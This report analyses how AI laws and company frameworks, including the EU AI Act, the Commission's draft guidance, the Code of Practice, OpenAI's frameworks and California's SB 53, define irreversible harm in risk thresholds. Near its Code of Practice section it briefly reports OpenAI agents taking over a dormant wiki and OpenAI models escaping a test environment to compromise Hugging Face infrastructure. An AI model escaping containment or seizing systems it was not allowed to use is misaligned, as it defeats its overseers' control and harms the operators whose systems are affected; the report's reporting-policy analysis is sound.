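# Defining irreversible harm in AI risk thresholds: fixed and technology-relative criteria

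## What "irreversible" can mean in a risk threshold

Irreversible harm is harm that cannot be undone. Lawmakers and AI companies give it special weight. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, companies have less time to report certain irreversible disruptions than to report a death. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for its most capable models, uses a related test to decide which dangers to track. But the word "irreversible" leaves open who would undo the harm, with what tools, by when and at what cost.

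Suppose a cyberattack destroys a power substation, which links high-voltage lines to a local grid, and engineers need two years to rebuild it. Most people would hesitate to call the harm irreversible, since the substation will stand again. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for companies that must report incidents, points the other way. Its signs of irreversibility include the loss of a substation that nobody can repair or replace "without years-long lead times" and any disruption that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure. The attack shows both signs, though whether it would fall under the reporting duty depends on how an AI system was involved. Neither the common view nor the guidance is mistaken, because they assume different deadlines for the repair.

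### Thresholds, and the work irreversibility does in them

A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity of harm above which a developer or regulator must act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general pattern as a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries have set specific numbers. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

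Nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI with that kind of confidence, partly because there are few past incidents to count. Developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that serve as a proxy for risk and trigger safeguards. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Developers set out such thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing their most capable models and deciding what safeguards those models need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were the most common type in these frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies still relied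 on them.

Irreversibility does three jobs in these laws and frameworks: selecting which risks to track, grading severity, and triggering reports.

Before anyone tests a model, OpenAI draws up a list of capabilities to track most closely. A capability qualifies only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Evaluators then measure what a model can do, but not whether anyone could repair the resulting damage, because OpenAI's staff already judged that when they drew up the list. OpenAI reviews the list periodically, but between reviews no test result would reveal a mistaken judgement about repair.

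Irreversibility is one of several considerations in grading severity. The Commission tells companies to weigh the permanence of damage to property alongside its cost and cultural significance, and points to reversibility as a factor in judging environmental damage. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that irreversibility makes a harm worse by removing the possibility of repair or compensation. Many severity thresholds still leave it out. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* names a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both thresholds measure only the size of the harm. The loss of one substation could fall well short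 of either and still be irreversible by the Commission's signs.

The AI Act's reporting rules treat irreversibility as a yes-or-no question. Companies must report harmful events that the Act classes as "serious incidents" to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A serious disruption that can be reversed does not count as a serious incident under the infrastructure heading, so the company has to report it only if it also falls under another heading, such as death or serious damage to property.

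A wrong answer has much worse consequences in some of these uses than in others. A company that wrongly calls a disruption irreversible files some unnecessary paperwork, but if a developer mistakes a lasting danger for a remediable one, it may leave that danger off the list for years. There is no obvious reason to use the same deadline for repair in every case.

### Four values that settle the answer

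A harm is irreversible relative to a set of actions *A*, a time limit *T*, a cost limit *C* and a restoration standard *S* if no action in *A* can meet *S* within *T* and *C*.

*A* depends on both the means of repair and who has them, so it is smaller for the utility alone than for the whole industry with government help. An action can be a plan with many steps. *T* runs from the moment of the harm. *S* is what people must regain for the harm to count as undone, which might be the same state as before, an equivalent function, or compensation. Enlarging *A*, extending *T* or raising *C* can make an irreversible harm reversible, but never the reverse. Making *S* more demanding can only make a reversible harm irreversible. A faster or cheaper way of doing an old job counts as a new member of *A*.

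Setting *T* and *C* means deciding how much time and cost to allow for repair, and people who write risk thresholds already settle comparable questions about prevention. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold needs a period within which the harm must occur. They suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but warn that this would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also say that someone has to decide how to trade off reducing risk against the cost of doing so. In many industries, the rule for the middle band of risk is to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

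A fixed criterion is a test of irreversibility whose answer does not change as technology improves. Whoever writes it settles all four values once. Under a technology-relative criterion, harm is irreversible if the means available at the time of assessment cannot undo it. The rule-writer still has to settle *T*, *C* and *S*, but *A* grows as technology does. (It can shrink too, when the last factory for a part closes or the engineers who understood an old control system retire.)

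The table shows the substation under three settings. The one-year limit is illustrative, and the last column assumes that by 2036 manufacturers can deliver and install a replacement in eight months.

| Criterion | *A* | *T* | *C* | *S* | Verdict in 2026 | Verdict in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with 2026 as a dated baseline | The methods and factories of 2026 | One year | No limit | A working substation | Irreversible | Irreversible |
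| Fixed, by physical possibility | Anything the laws of physics allow | No limit | No limit | A working substation | Reversible | Reversible |
| Technology-relative | Whatever the industry can do on the day of assessment | One year | No limit | A working substation | Irreversible | Reversible |

Two fixed criteria give opposite verdicts that never change, so a fixed criterion can be lenient or strict. A test of physical possibility would classify nearly all damage to machinery as reversible. A dated baseline, which permanently uses the technology of a named year as its yardstick, still classifies the harms on its original list as irreversible long after engineers have learned to deal with them. Cost can also change the verdict in the last row. If the eight-month replacement costs ten times the normal price and *C* is twice the normal price, the technology-relative verdict in 2036 returns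 to irreversible.

The years-long lead times the Commission mentions can change, although its phrase reads like a fixed fact about substations. They depend on how many factories make transformers and how many orders those factories already have. A company applying the same words in 2026 and in 2036 could therefore properly reach different answers. To make the test fixed, the Commission would have to specify the lead times of a particular year.

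All three rows use the same restoration standard, and changing it changes the results again. Suppose *S* is electricity in people's homes. The grid operator might manage that within days by rerouting current or trucking in generators, and then the harm is reversible even by the 2026 baseline, with the substation still in ruins. The AI Act's own phrase refers to disruption of the "management or operation" of infrastructure, which suggests that service is what counts, while the Commission's signs include the destruction of specialised equipment. Or suppose *S* includes the lives of patients whose ventilators stopped during the blackout. No repair to the grid achieves that. (Whether death itself is irreversible whatever medicine can do is an older dispute among philosophers.)

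Comparisons between harms are hard to interpret when the values are unstated. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm by irreversibility and put infrastructure second, one place above bodily harm. Yet they describe infrastructure damage as partly reversible, though slow and expensive to repair, and some injuries and deaths as completely irreversible. Their standard also varies by category. Financial harm ranks last because restitution and insurance can compensate for it, while ecological harm ranks first because ecosystems may take centuries to recover naturally, if they recover at all. They score duration separately and class harms lasting one to ten years as medium-term and "possibly reversible". A loss that takes two years to rebuild is therefore an intermediate case on their scale, although the Commission would probably treat it as irreversible.

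### Harms, courses of events and conditions

In the substation case, the damage is already done. People also use "irreversible" for a course of events that will lead to harm. For example, an engineered virus may have infected only a few dozen people, none of them seriously ill yet, but no vaccine or quarantine could stop it from killing thousands. OpenAI's term "irremediable" covers such situations, in which severe harms have become inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI also applies the term to AI self-improvement, where the concern is a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in what AI systems can do.

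The schema still fits a course of events if *S* becomes "the harm does not happen" and *T* becomes the time remaining before it does, which no rule-writer can choose. Whether a harm can be averted and whether it can be repaired are separate questions, and they can have opposite answers. Operators may have no way to halt a blackout once it starts to cascade, yet they may restore all the power by the following evening. Staff at a chemical plant may be able to stop a leak at any moment, but if they are slow, someone dies. Reporters do not always distinguish the two questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* rendered OpenAI's criterion as "immediate or irreversible dangers", which turns a test about averting harm into one about repairing it. OpenAI may also drop the criterion: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the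 Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework.

A condition can be irreversible before it has hurt anybody. The standard example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Ziosi and colleagues list recalling a deployed model among the options when its risk proves unacceptable. A developer can do this when the model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. European rules already require reporting of something close to this condition. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches of the most capable general-purpose models, including the theft of weights.

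Whether a condition can be reversed does not determine whether the resulting harm can be. The weights of a weak model may circulate forever without doing damage, and software makers may patch the flaws that a stronger model could have exploited. A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but if the model has already helped someone destroy a substation that takes two years to rebuild, switching it off does not shorten the rebuild.

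### Cannot, will not, and not known

This report calls harm irreversible if it cannot be undone, which depends on what *A* contains, and permanent if it will not be undone, which depends on what people do. Suppose the utility could rebuild but decides to close the site because most of its customers have moved away. The loss is permanent, though it was reversible. If *T* is one year and the utility does rebuild, but needs longer than that, the loss is irreversible under that setting but not permanent. The Commission's draft blurs this distinction by using "permanent disablement" for a substation that takes years to replace but may well be replaced. The distinction matters for a risk threshold because a developer estimating the chance of permanent harm has to guess at future budgets and politics, while for irreversible harm it needs an account of the means of repair.

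Whether harm is "not known to be undoable" depends on the available evidence. Two days after the attack, engineers may not have established whether the transformers are beyond repair, and staff at a registry office whose files the attackers encrypted may not know whether a clean backup exists. The Commission says the company should submit an initial report if it is still unclear at the two-day deadline whether the incident is irreversible. That seems right for reporting, where a false alarm does little harm. The same rule would be much less useful for selecting risks, because nobody has tried to repair a kind of harm that has never occurred, so almost any new danger would qualify.

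Ignorance also makes it harder to judge afterwards whether a loss was correctly called irreversible. If the registry finds its backup in a drawer, the loss was reversible from the start and the officials who called it irreversible were wrong. If there was no backup, and ten years later someone invents a way to break the encryption, then *A* has grown, and by a technology-relative criterion the officials' verdict was correct when they gave it. The two histories look much the same from the outside, because in both cases officials declared the register lost for good and later recovered it.

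## How current AI laws and company frameworks word the test

Whether the registry officials decided correctly depends on the rule they were applying, and current rules differ. European law requires some irreversible disruptions to be reported quickly but doesn't define "irreversible". OpenAI considers whether anyone could feasibly prevent the harm. California's legislators left out irreversibility and used deaths and monetary damage instead.

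### The European reporting duty

Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists the outcomes that make an incident a serious incident. Only one of them, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", has to be irreversible. The European Commission's draft guidance counts temporary impairment and a stay in hospital as serious harm to health, so an incident can be reportable even if the patient recovers within a week, whereas a power grid failure that is fixed within a week is not reportable, at least under the infrastructure heading.

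Legislators probably wanted to limit which failures count, since power, water and payment systems fail fairly often and usually recover. The Commission gives a similar reason for narrowly reading a different heading, on fundamental rights, saying that authorities would otherwise receive many reports about incidents that need no action from them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions the Commission quotes, also counts a disruption of infrastructure as a "serious AI incident" only if it is serious and irreversible. But it has a lower category, "AI incident", which covers disruptions of any kind. Under the AI Act, ordinary incidents carry no reporting duty, so a disruption that falls outside the upper category need not be reported.

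Suppose an AI system that balances a national grid malfunctions and the country loses power for four days, but engineers then restore everything and no equipment is lost. On the Commission's reading, this outage is serious because it disrupts social and economic activity, but it shows none of the Commission's signs of irreversibility. The provider (the company that supplies the system) therefore does not have to report it under the infrastructure heading. It would have to report within 10 days if somebody died, or within 15 if people were hospitalized. If the same malfunction had wrecked a single substation with a three-year wait for parts, far fewer people would have noticed, but the deadline could have been two days.

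Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system involved in a serious incident must report it, investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could compromise a later inquiry into the causes. Once notified of the incident, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A disruption of critical infrastructure triggers these duties only if it is irreversible or the incident counts as serious on another ground.

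Network security officials would still hear about the four-day blackout. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires operators of essential services to report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption can be reversed. The Commission's draft treats an incident reported under NIS2 for severe disruption as serious under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. For many events that network security officials already know about, then, whether the officials who supervise AI are also told depends on whether the disruption counts as irreversible.

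Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, some providers that already have equivalent duties under another EU law need to tell the AI authorities only about infringements of fundamental rights. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists NIS2 as one of these equivalent laws and includes systems that manage energy, water and transport among those affected. On that reading, the two-day rule would mostly apply to providers who supply the software but have no comparable duty of their own, a much smaller group than the Act's definition suggests.

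### The Commission's signs of irreversibility

The Commission gives companies a list of "aspects" to take into account instead of a definition, and the entries set different conditions. A disabled rail junction, substation or landing station counts if it would take years to repair or replace. Specialised equipment counts if it is "not readily available", with no period given. Patient data, civil registries and financial records count if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them, however long the attempt takes. A satellite counts if its destruction vacates an orbital slot or frequency and replacing it requires a procedure that typically takes years. Contamination of water, soil or air counts without any further condition.

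The draft sets the time limit *T* at something like two years or more for nodes and satellites and leaves it open elsewhere. It never mentions the cost limit *C*. It doesn't specify the available actions *A* either, although lead times and "readily available" only make sense relative to the suppliers that exist at the time. The satellite entry is unusual because part of the loss is institutional, so an operator with a spare satellite in a warehouse could still face years of procedure.

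Read literally, the contamination entry counts a spill as a sign of irreversible disruption even if a river flushes it out in a week. Freshfields avoids this by treating the entries as examples of one general test, under which a disruption is irreversible if restoration "is not reliably possible without long lead times". This reading is sensible and gives companies a test for cases the Commission didn't think of, but the Commission didn't write that test. Freshfields adds delay as a condition for contamination and lost records, where the draft has none, and changes "years-long" to "long". An undersea-cable landing station that is out of action for eight months while its operator waits for a specialist crew would meet the law firm's test but not the Commission's condition for disabled nodes. A compliance officer who had read only the firm's summary could therefore report an outage that they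 wouldn't have reported after reading the draft.

"Irreversible" also overlaps with "serious". The Commission lists the destruction of key infrastructure as an example of serious disruption, and the need to rebuild infrastructure as a sign of irreversible disruption. The same damage can therefore meet both criteria, so "irreversible" adds little to "serious" where something has been physically destroyed. It matters as a separate criterion mainly for outages and lost data.

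Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission uses other restoration standards. When judging damage to property, companies should consider whether the owner can restore it to its former state, which is a stricter standard than regaining an equivalent function. For the environment, the Commission cites a directive on environmental crime that covers "irreversible or long-lasting" widespread damage. Including "long-lasting" makes the rule easier to apply, because a court that finds decades of damage need not decide whether the ecosystem could ever recover. The AI Act's infrastructure heading has no such alternative, so the Commission had to stretch "irreversible" to cover a substation that will be rebuilt in a few years.

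### Whether the guidance is final, and when the duty starts

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice that accompanied the draft, lists the rules as due to apply from August 2026. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from the same month.

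Neither happened on schedule. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to its recitals, late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still refers to the incident guidance as a draft. According to the bank, incident reporting will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

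An online copy of Article 73 still shows the old date of 2 August 2026, though the same website's copy of Article 7 shows the new dates. The Omnibus may have postponed the rules that make a system high-risk without changing the reporting article's own date. In that case, Article 73 would already apply, but no provider would be subject to it yet, and the bank's dates would be the ones that count in practice. It is therefore probable that no provider will have to file a two-day report under Article 73 before December 2027 and that the Commission has time to replace its list with a clearer test.

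### Reversibility in the choice of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act contains another test of reversal, which is explicitly technology-relative. Article 7 lets the Commission add a new use to Annex III if the use falls in an area already on the list and poses a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights. In deciding whether the risk is great enough, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how easily the outcome could be corrected or reversed with the "technical solutions available" (quoted from the copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

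"Available" ties *A* to the day of assessment, and "easily" implies low values of *C* and *T* without giving numbers. Suppose an AI system misfiles thousands of customs declarations. Correcting them by hand might take a year in 2027, but by 2032 a program might do it overnight by comparing the declarations with shipping records. The same outcome would then weigh in favour of listing the system in 2027 and against listing it in 2032.

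The same sentence has an exception. If an outcome harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the Commission may not treat it as easy to reverse, whatever the technical solutions. For those outcomes the criterion is fixed, and no advance in medicine can alter the verdict. A broken arm that heals in six weeks therefore falls on the same side as a lost one. (Neither is "irreversible" in the Act's terms, since failing to be easily reversible is a much weaker condition.)

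The exception covers almost every case the rule would apply to, because a use can join the list only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Commission must ignore remedies for those harms. Technical solutions can therefore affect only how the Commission assesses other damage, such as a purely financial loss. In practice, a company could not keep its product off the list by arguing that doctors can now treat the injuries it causes.

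Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, but "with the exclusion of claims for damages". A right to sue for money therefore doesn't help a company's case. Khan and Prithula, by contrast, counted compensation when they ranked financial harm as the most reversible kind.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, a duty the draft guidance does not cover. The European Commission (2025) published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help providers comply. The Code is voluntary, according to the drafting chairs' statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but the duties it covers are legally binding. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026)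 reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Companies that sign the Code must identify their models' systemic risks, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU market. One characteristic that helps identify such a risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which the Code describes as persistent changes that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate, or are permanently irreversible".

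This is the most complete wording in the European texts. "Effort" and "resources" correspond to *C*, and "time" to *T*. Because of the "or", a company need not decide whether a harm is impossible to repair or only very hard to repair, since both count. The substation is hard to classify under a rule that uses only "irreversible", but it fits the first half of this one. The word "extraordinary" is harder to apply, because it has no number attached and presumably means extraordinary by present standards. Before software could read handwriting, reconstructing a corrupted registry from millions of scanned letters might have taken hundreds of clerks several years. Afterwards the job might be routine, and the loss would no longer have the characteristic unless it fell under the second half.

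This characteristic has limited influence, however. The Code lists it as "contributing", alongside others such as high velocity and a tendency to cascade, and separately from the essential characteristics, which come from the Act's definition. In cases of doubt, signatories are to read the whole appendix in the light of the probability and severity of harm. They must always treat weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Reversibility can therefore affect only whether other risks that a company identifies count as systemic.

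For reporting, the Code returns to the Act's phrase. If a company's model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report it within two days of learning that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough, but the Code has no matching rule for a suspicion that the disruption is irreversible. The Commission's draft tells companies to file an initial report if irreversibility is still unclear after two days, but it covers only providers of high-risk systems. A model developer that knows its model disabled a port's control system, but doesn't know whether the damage will last, therefore has no explicit instruction. The Code lets it file an incomplete report that records what it does not yet know, so filing early would be the cautious choice.

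After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after the resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has taken corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related risks. The words "if possible" allow an incident to count as resolved even when the harm cannot be undone. Without them, a company that permanently lost a registry would have to keep sending updates indefinitely.

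The Code also narrows the gap in the Act for disruptions that turn out to be reversible. It defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. An attack that shut down a water plant and came within minutes of ruining its pumps would seem to qualify. Hennis points out that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, whereas under the Code they can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on the model. The company does not have to notify the authorities within two days of a near miss.

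Only the two-day deadline in the Code depends on irreversibility. The five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not the damage can be repaired. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence over the Code's terms, has no separate category for such breaches. A breach that harmed no person, property, environment, protected right or critical infrastructure would therefore fall under the Code's five-day deadline but outside the Act's definition.

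The first cases suggest that companies and lawyers will spend more time on borderline cases of the definition than on lasting damage. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis found it hard to fit the event into the Act's definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He suggests that OpenAI had other reasons to report, including that it had just promised broader disclosure and that signatories recognise in the Code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

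A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the same breach to call for stronger information-sharing requirements. If authorities mainly want early warning, irreversible damage is a poor test for what must be reported, because they can learn as much about a model from an attack whose damage is repairable as from one whose damage is permanent.

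### OpenAI's alternative of speed or remedy

OpenAI applies its test before any incident, when it decides which capabilities to track most closely. The fifth criterion in the *Preparedness Framework* requires that severe harms are "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures ...". Because "or" joins the two conditions, an outcome fails the criterion only if its harms arrive slowly and somebody could feasibly prevent them in the meantime.

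A cyberattack that disables the safety systems of several chemical plants and kills thousands of people within the hour meets OpenAI's criterion on speed alone, so OpenAI's staff need not consider remedies. An engineered virus that spreads for two months before its victims fall seriously ill does not obviously meet the criterion on speed. It still qualifies if no vaccine or quarantine could stop it, because the deaths are then inevitable, but not if health services could stop it. The criterion can therefore exclude a danger that would kill as many people as the cyberattack if health services were slow to act.

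The "irremediable" half of OpenAI's test is technology-relative. Whether a measure is feasible depends on the drugs, factories and hospitals that exist at the time of the assessment, and OpenAI doesn't specify when that is. It also doesn't set a cost limit or specify whose measures count, though a wealthy government with a stock of antivirals has options that a city hospital lacks. OpenAI describes its highest biological threshold partly in terms of a danger that could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards", which suggests that it means the resources of whole societies.

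The fourth criterion instead requires an outcome to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the example of tools "available as of 2021", which ties the baseline to a date. It uses the same year in its threshold for helping novices create known biological threats, and it measures AI self-improvement against the speed of its own research in 2024. Its list of criteria therefore fixes the baseline for the means of causing harm but lets the baseline for the means of averting it change over time.

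Fixing the first baseline at 2021 is understandable. If OpenAI compared each new model with the best tools on the market, including last year's models, each might seem to add very little even as the total danger grew. A comparison with 2021 counts the whole increase since then. OpenAI gives no reason for not also fixing the baseline for whether harm can be remedied. The odd result is that better medicine might remove a capability from the list, although better tools for making weapons cannot.

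The two criteria also treat AI differently. OpenAI excludes frontier AI from the tools that an attacker is assumed to have already, but doesn't specify whether defenders may use it. If a model released in 2028 could design a vaccine for any new virus within a day, and that counted as a feasible measure, progress in AI could remove from the list a danger that earlier progress had added. Whether it should count depends on how quickly factories could produce the vaccine and whether people would take it, and testing the model can't settle either question.

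It is hard to tell whether the fifth criterion has ever changed OpenAI's list. The company keeps a second list of capabilities that do not meet all its criteria, including nuclear and radiological assistance and the ability to replicate without human help. It says these capabilities either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk themselves. It does not mention remedies as a reason for excluding any of them.

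OpenAI notes that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed its criteria. Meta's 2025 text had paired immediate with irremediable outcomes in much the same way. The current version of OpenAI's text dates from April 2025, before the rewrite that Constantin reported.

### Thresholds that count deaths and dollars

OpenAI left irreversibility out of both the definition of systemic risk and the risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, mainly those of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses applies to any single incident to which a model could materially contribute. SB 53 uses the same figures but counts serious injuries along with deaths. New York's RAISE Act takes the same general approach. When the legislature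 passed it in 2025, the threshold was 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the Code. Its definition includes no test of reversal, although the Code has one. The two do not conflict, because the Code makes reversibility only a contributing characteristic, but someone who relied on the summary would not learn how OpenAI had weighed it.

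There are good reasons to leave out the word "irreversible". Investigators can count deaths and add up losses after an event without knowing about future repair methods. Forecasters already find it hard to estimate how many people an attack would kill, and having to guess the supply of electrical transformers in 2031 as well would add error. Companies also need legal advice on what vague words mean. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) published an alert that explains the key terms of the Commission's draft. A threshold of 50 deaths needs little explanation, though a company may well dispute whether its model "materially" contributed to the deaths.

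A threshold of $1 billion in losses also indirectly gives some weight to irreversibility, because damage that takes longer to repair usually causes larger losses. If damaged equipment takes three years to replace instead of three days, customers go without it for longer.

The $1 billion damage threshold works badly for things that have no market price. An attack could destroy every copy of a small country's land register without killing anyone. The files themselves might be worth a few million dollars, but families who could no longer prove that they own their homes could be in dispute for decades. The attack would meet the threshold only if investigators could trace $1 billion in losses from those disputes to it. An attack that ruined $1 billion of mass-produced, fully insured goods would meet the threshold even if factories replaced everything within months. The threshold also applies only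 to single incidents, so it excludes gradual losses, such as those from a hundred small attacks that each corrupt one hospital's records.

A count of deaths and dollars also misses events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights. Regulators can cover these with a separate rule, as the Code does by applying its five-day deadline to such thefts.

Adding the word "irreversible" to these laws would not necessarily help. If California's legislators required a catastrophe to be both large and irreversible, their law would cover less than it does now, and developers would have a new way to argue that a risk doesn't count. The AI Act's infrastructure heading requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible. OpenAI requires severity in every case, so a small harm never qualifies, no matter how long it lasts. To cover the land register example, legislators would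 have to make irreversibility an alternative to size, for example by covering incidents that cause $1 billion in damage *or* the irreversible loss of records on which many people's legal rights depend. None of the laws or frameworks discussed here does that for AI.

The table compares the main wordings as they stood in October 2026.

| Text | Wording on reversal | What depends on it | Means of repair that count | Limits on time and cost | Status |
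|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49)(b) | "Serious and irreversible disruption" | Whether an infrastructure failure counts as a serious incident, with a two-day deadline | Not specified | None | In the Act; reporting on high-risk systems probably starts in December 2027 |
| European Commission's draft guidance | Rebuilding, contamination, lost records, disabled nodes, lost satellites | How providers read the phrase above | Apparently those of the day | Years for nodes and satellites, otherwise open | Draft |
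| AI Act, Article 7(2) | "Easily corrigible or reversible" | Additions to the list of high-risk uses | Available technical solutions, but none for harm to health, safety or rights | "Easily" | In the Act; same dates as the high-risk rules |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1 | "Difficult or impossible to reverse" | Identification of further systemic risks | Not specified | "Extraordinary effort, resources, or time" | Voluntary |
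| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Same phrase as Article 3(49)(b) | Two-day deadline for model developers | Not specified | None | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Which capabilities the company tracks most closely | "Feasible measures", undated | "Feasible" | Company policy, reportedly under revision |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | None | Nothing; over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Company policy, written to meet legal duties |
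| California's SB 53 | None | Nothing; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | State law |

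## The case for fixed criteria

Most of the wordings compared above either don't specify the means of repair or tie them to the present day, so the harms they cover can change as engineering and medicine improve. A rule-writer who wants the covered harms to stay the same has to specify the means of repair in advance, and there are three main ways to do this.

Under the strictest test, physical impossibility, harm is irreversible only if no process allowed by the laws of nature could restore what people have lost. Kahn and O'Neill, an economist and an environmental scientist, give the extinction of a species as an example. They don't count mercury in lake sediment, which someone could in principle dig out.

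Harm is irreversible under a natural-recovery test if the damaged thing will not heal by itself within a set period, even if people could repair it. Regulators use a similar test to classify chemicals that injure the eye.

A rule-writer can also list physical or institutional facts, such as the loss of every copy of a land register. Any harm on the list counts as irreversible, so nobody has to assess whether it could be repaired. The Commission's signs of irreversible disruption resemble such a list, though some of them depend on current lead times.

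The table applies the tests to six harms. The ten-year period and the list are both illustrative. The list has only three entries: the extinction of a species, the destruction of a high-voltage substation and the loss of every copy of a public register.

| Harm | Physical impossibility | No natural recovery within ten years | Illustrative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A species dies out | Arguably irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
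| Every copy of a land register burns | Arguably irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| An attack destroys a substation | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Mercury settles in a lake bed | Reversible | Probably irreversible | Not listed |
| A chemical scars someone's cornea | Reversible | Irreversible | Not listed |
| A window breaks | Reversible | Irreversible | Not listed |

A natural-recovery test doesn't work for buildings and machinery because they never repair themselves, so every broken window or blown fuse would count as irreversible. For AI risks, the test makes sense only where the damage is to bodies or ecosystems, as with an engineered virus or a chemical release. Damage to power grids and public records needs a different test.

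### Physical impossibility

Environmental lawyers and philosophers have argued about the word "irreversible" for longer than AI regulators have, because it appears in the precautionary principle. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) quotes the version that governments adopted at Rio in 1992. Under that version, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

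*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term in writing on the precautionary principle and sustainable development. For each sense, it identifies what the term applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. A rule-writer who wants a fixed criterion has to know which sense is meant. The laws of thermodynamics don't vary by place or time, but whether something costs too much to undo depends on prices, so an economic test is fixed only if the rule-writer names a date.

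A strictly thermodynamic test is too broad because it covers everything. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. Ruhl (2007), in the blog post *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, makes the same observation about complex systems. *Irreversible loss* (2022), a chapter on what people owe to future generations, proposes a narrower conception in response to the objection that this makes the notion empty.

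Which harms are irreversible under a physical test depends on the restoration standard. If *S* is the same state as before, down to the last molecule, nobody can undo a broken window. If an equivalent function is enough, as it was for the substation, nearly all damage to machinery is reversible. Pols and Romijn argue that a useful definition must make neither every change irreversible nor every change reversible merely because people could undo it with enough time, energy and resources.

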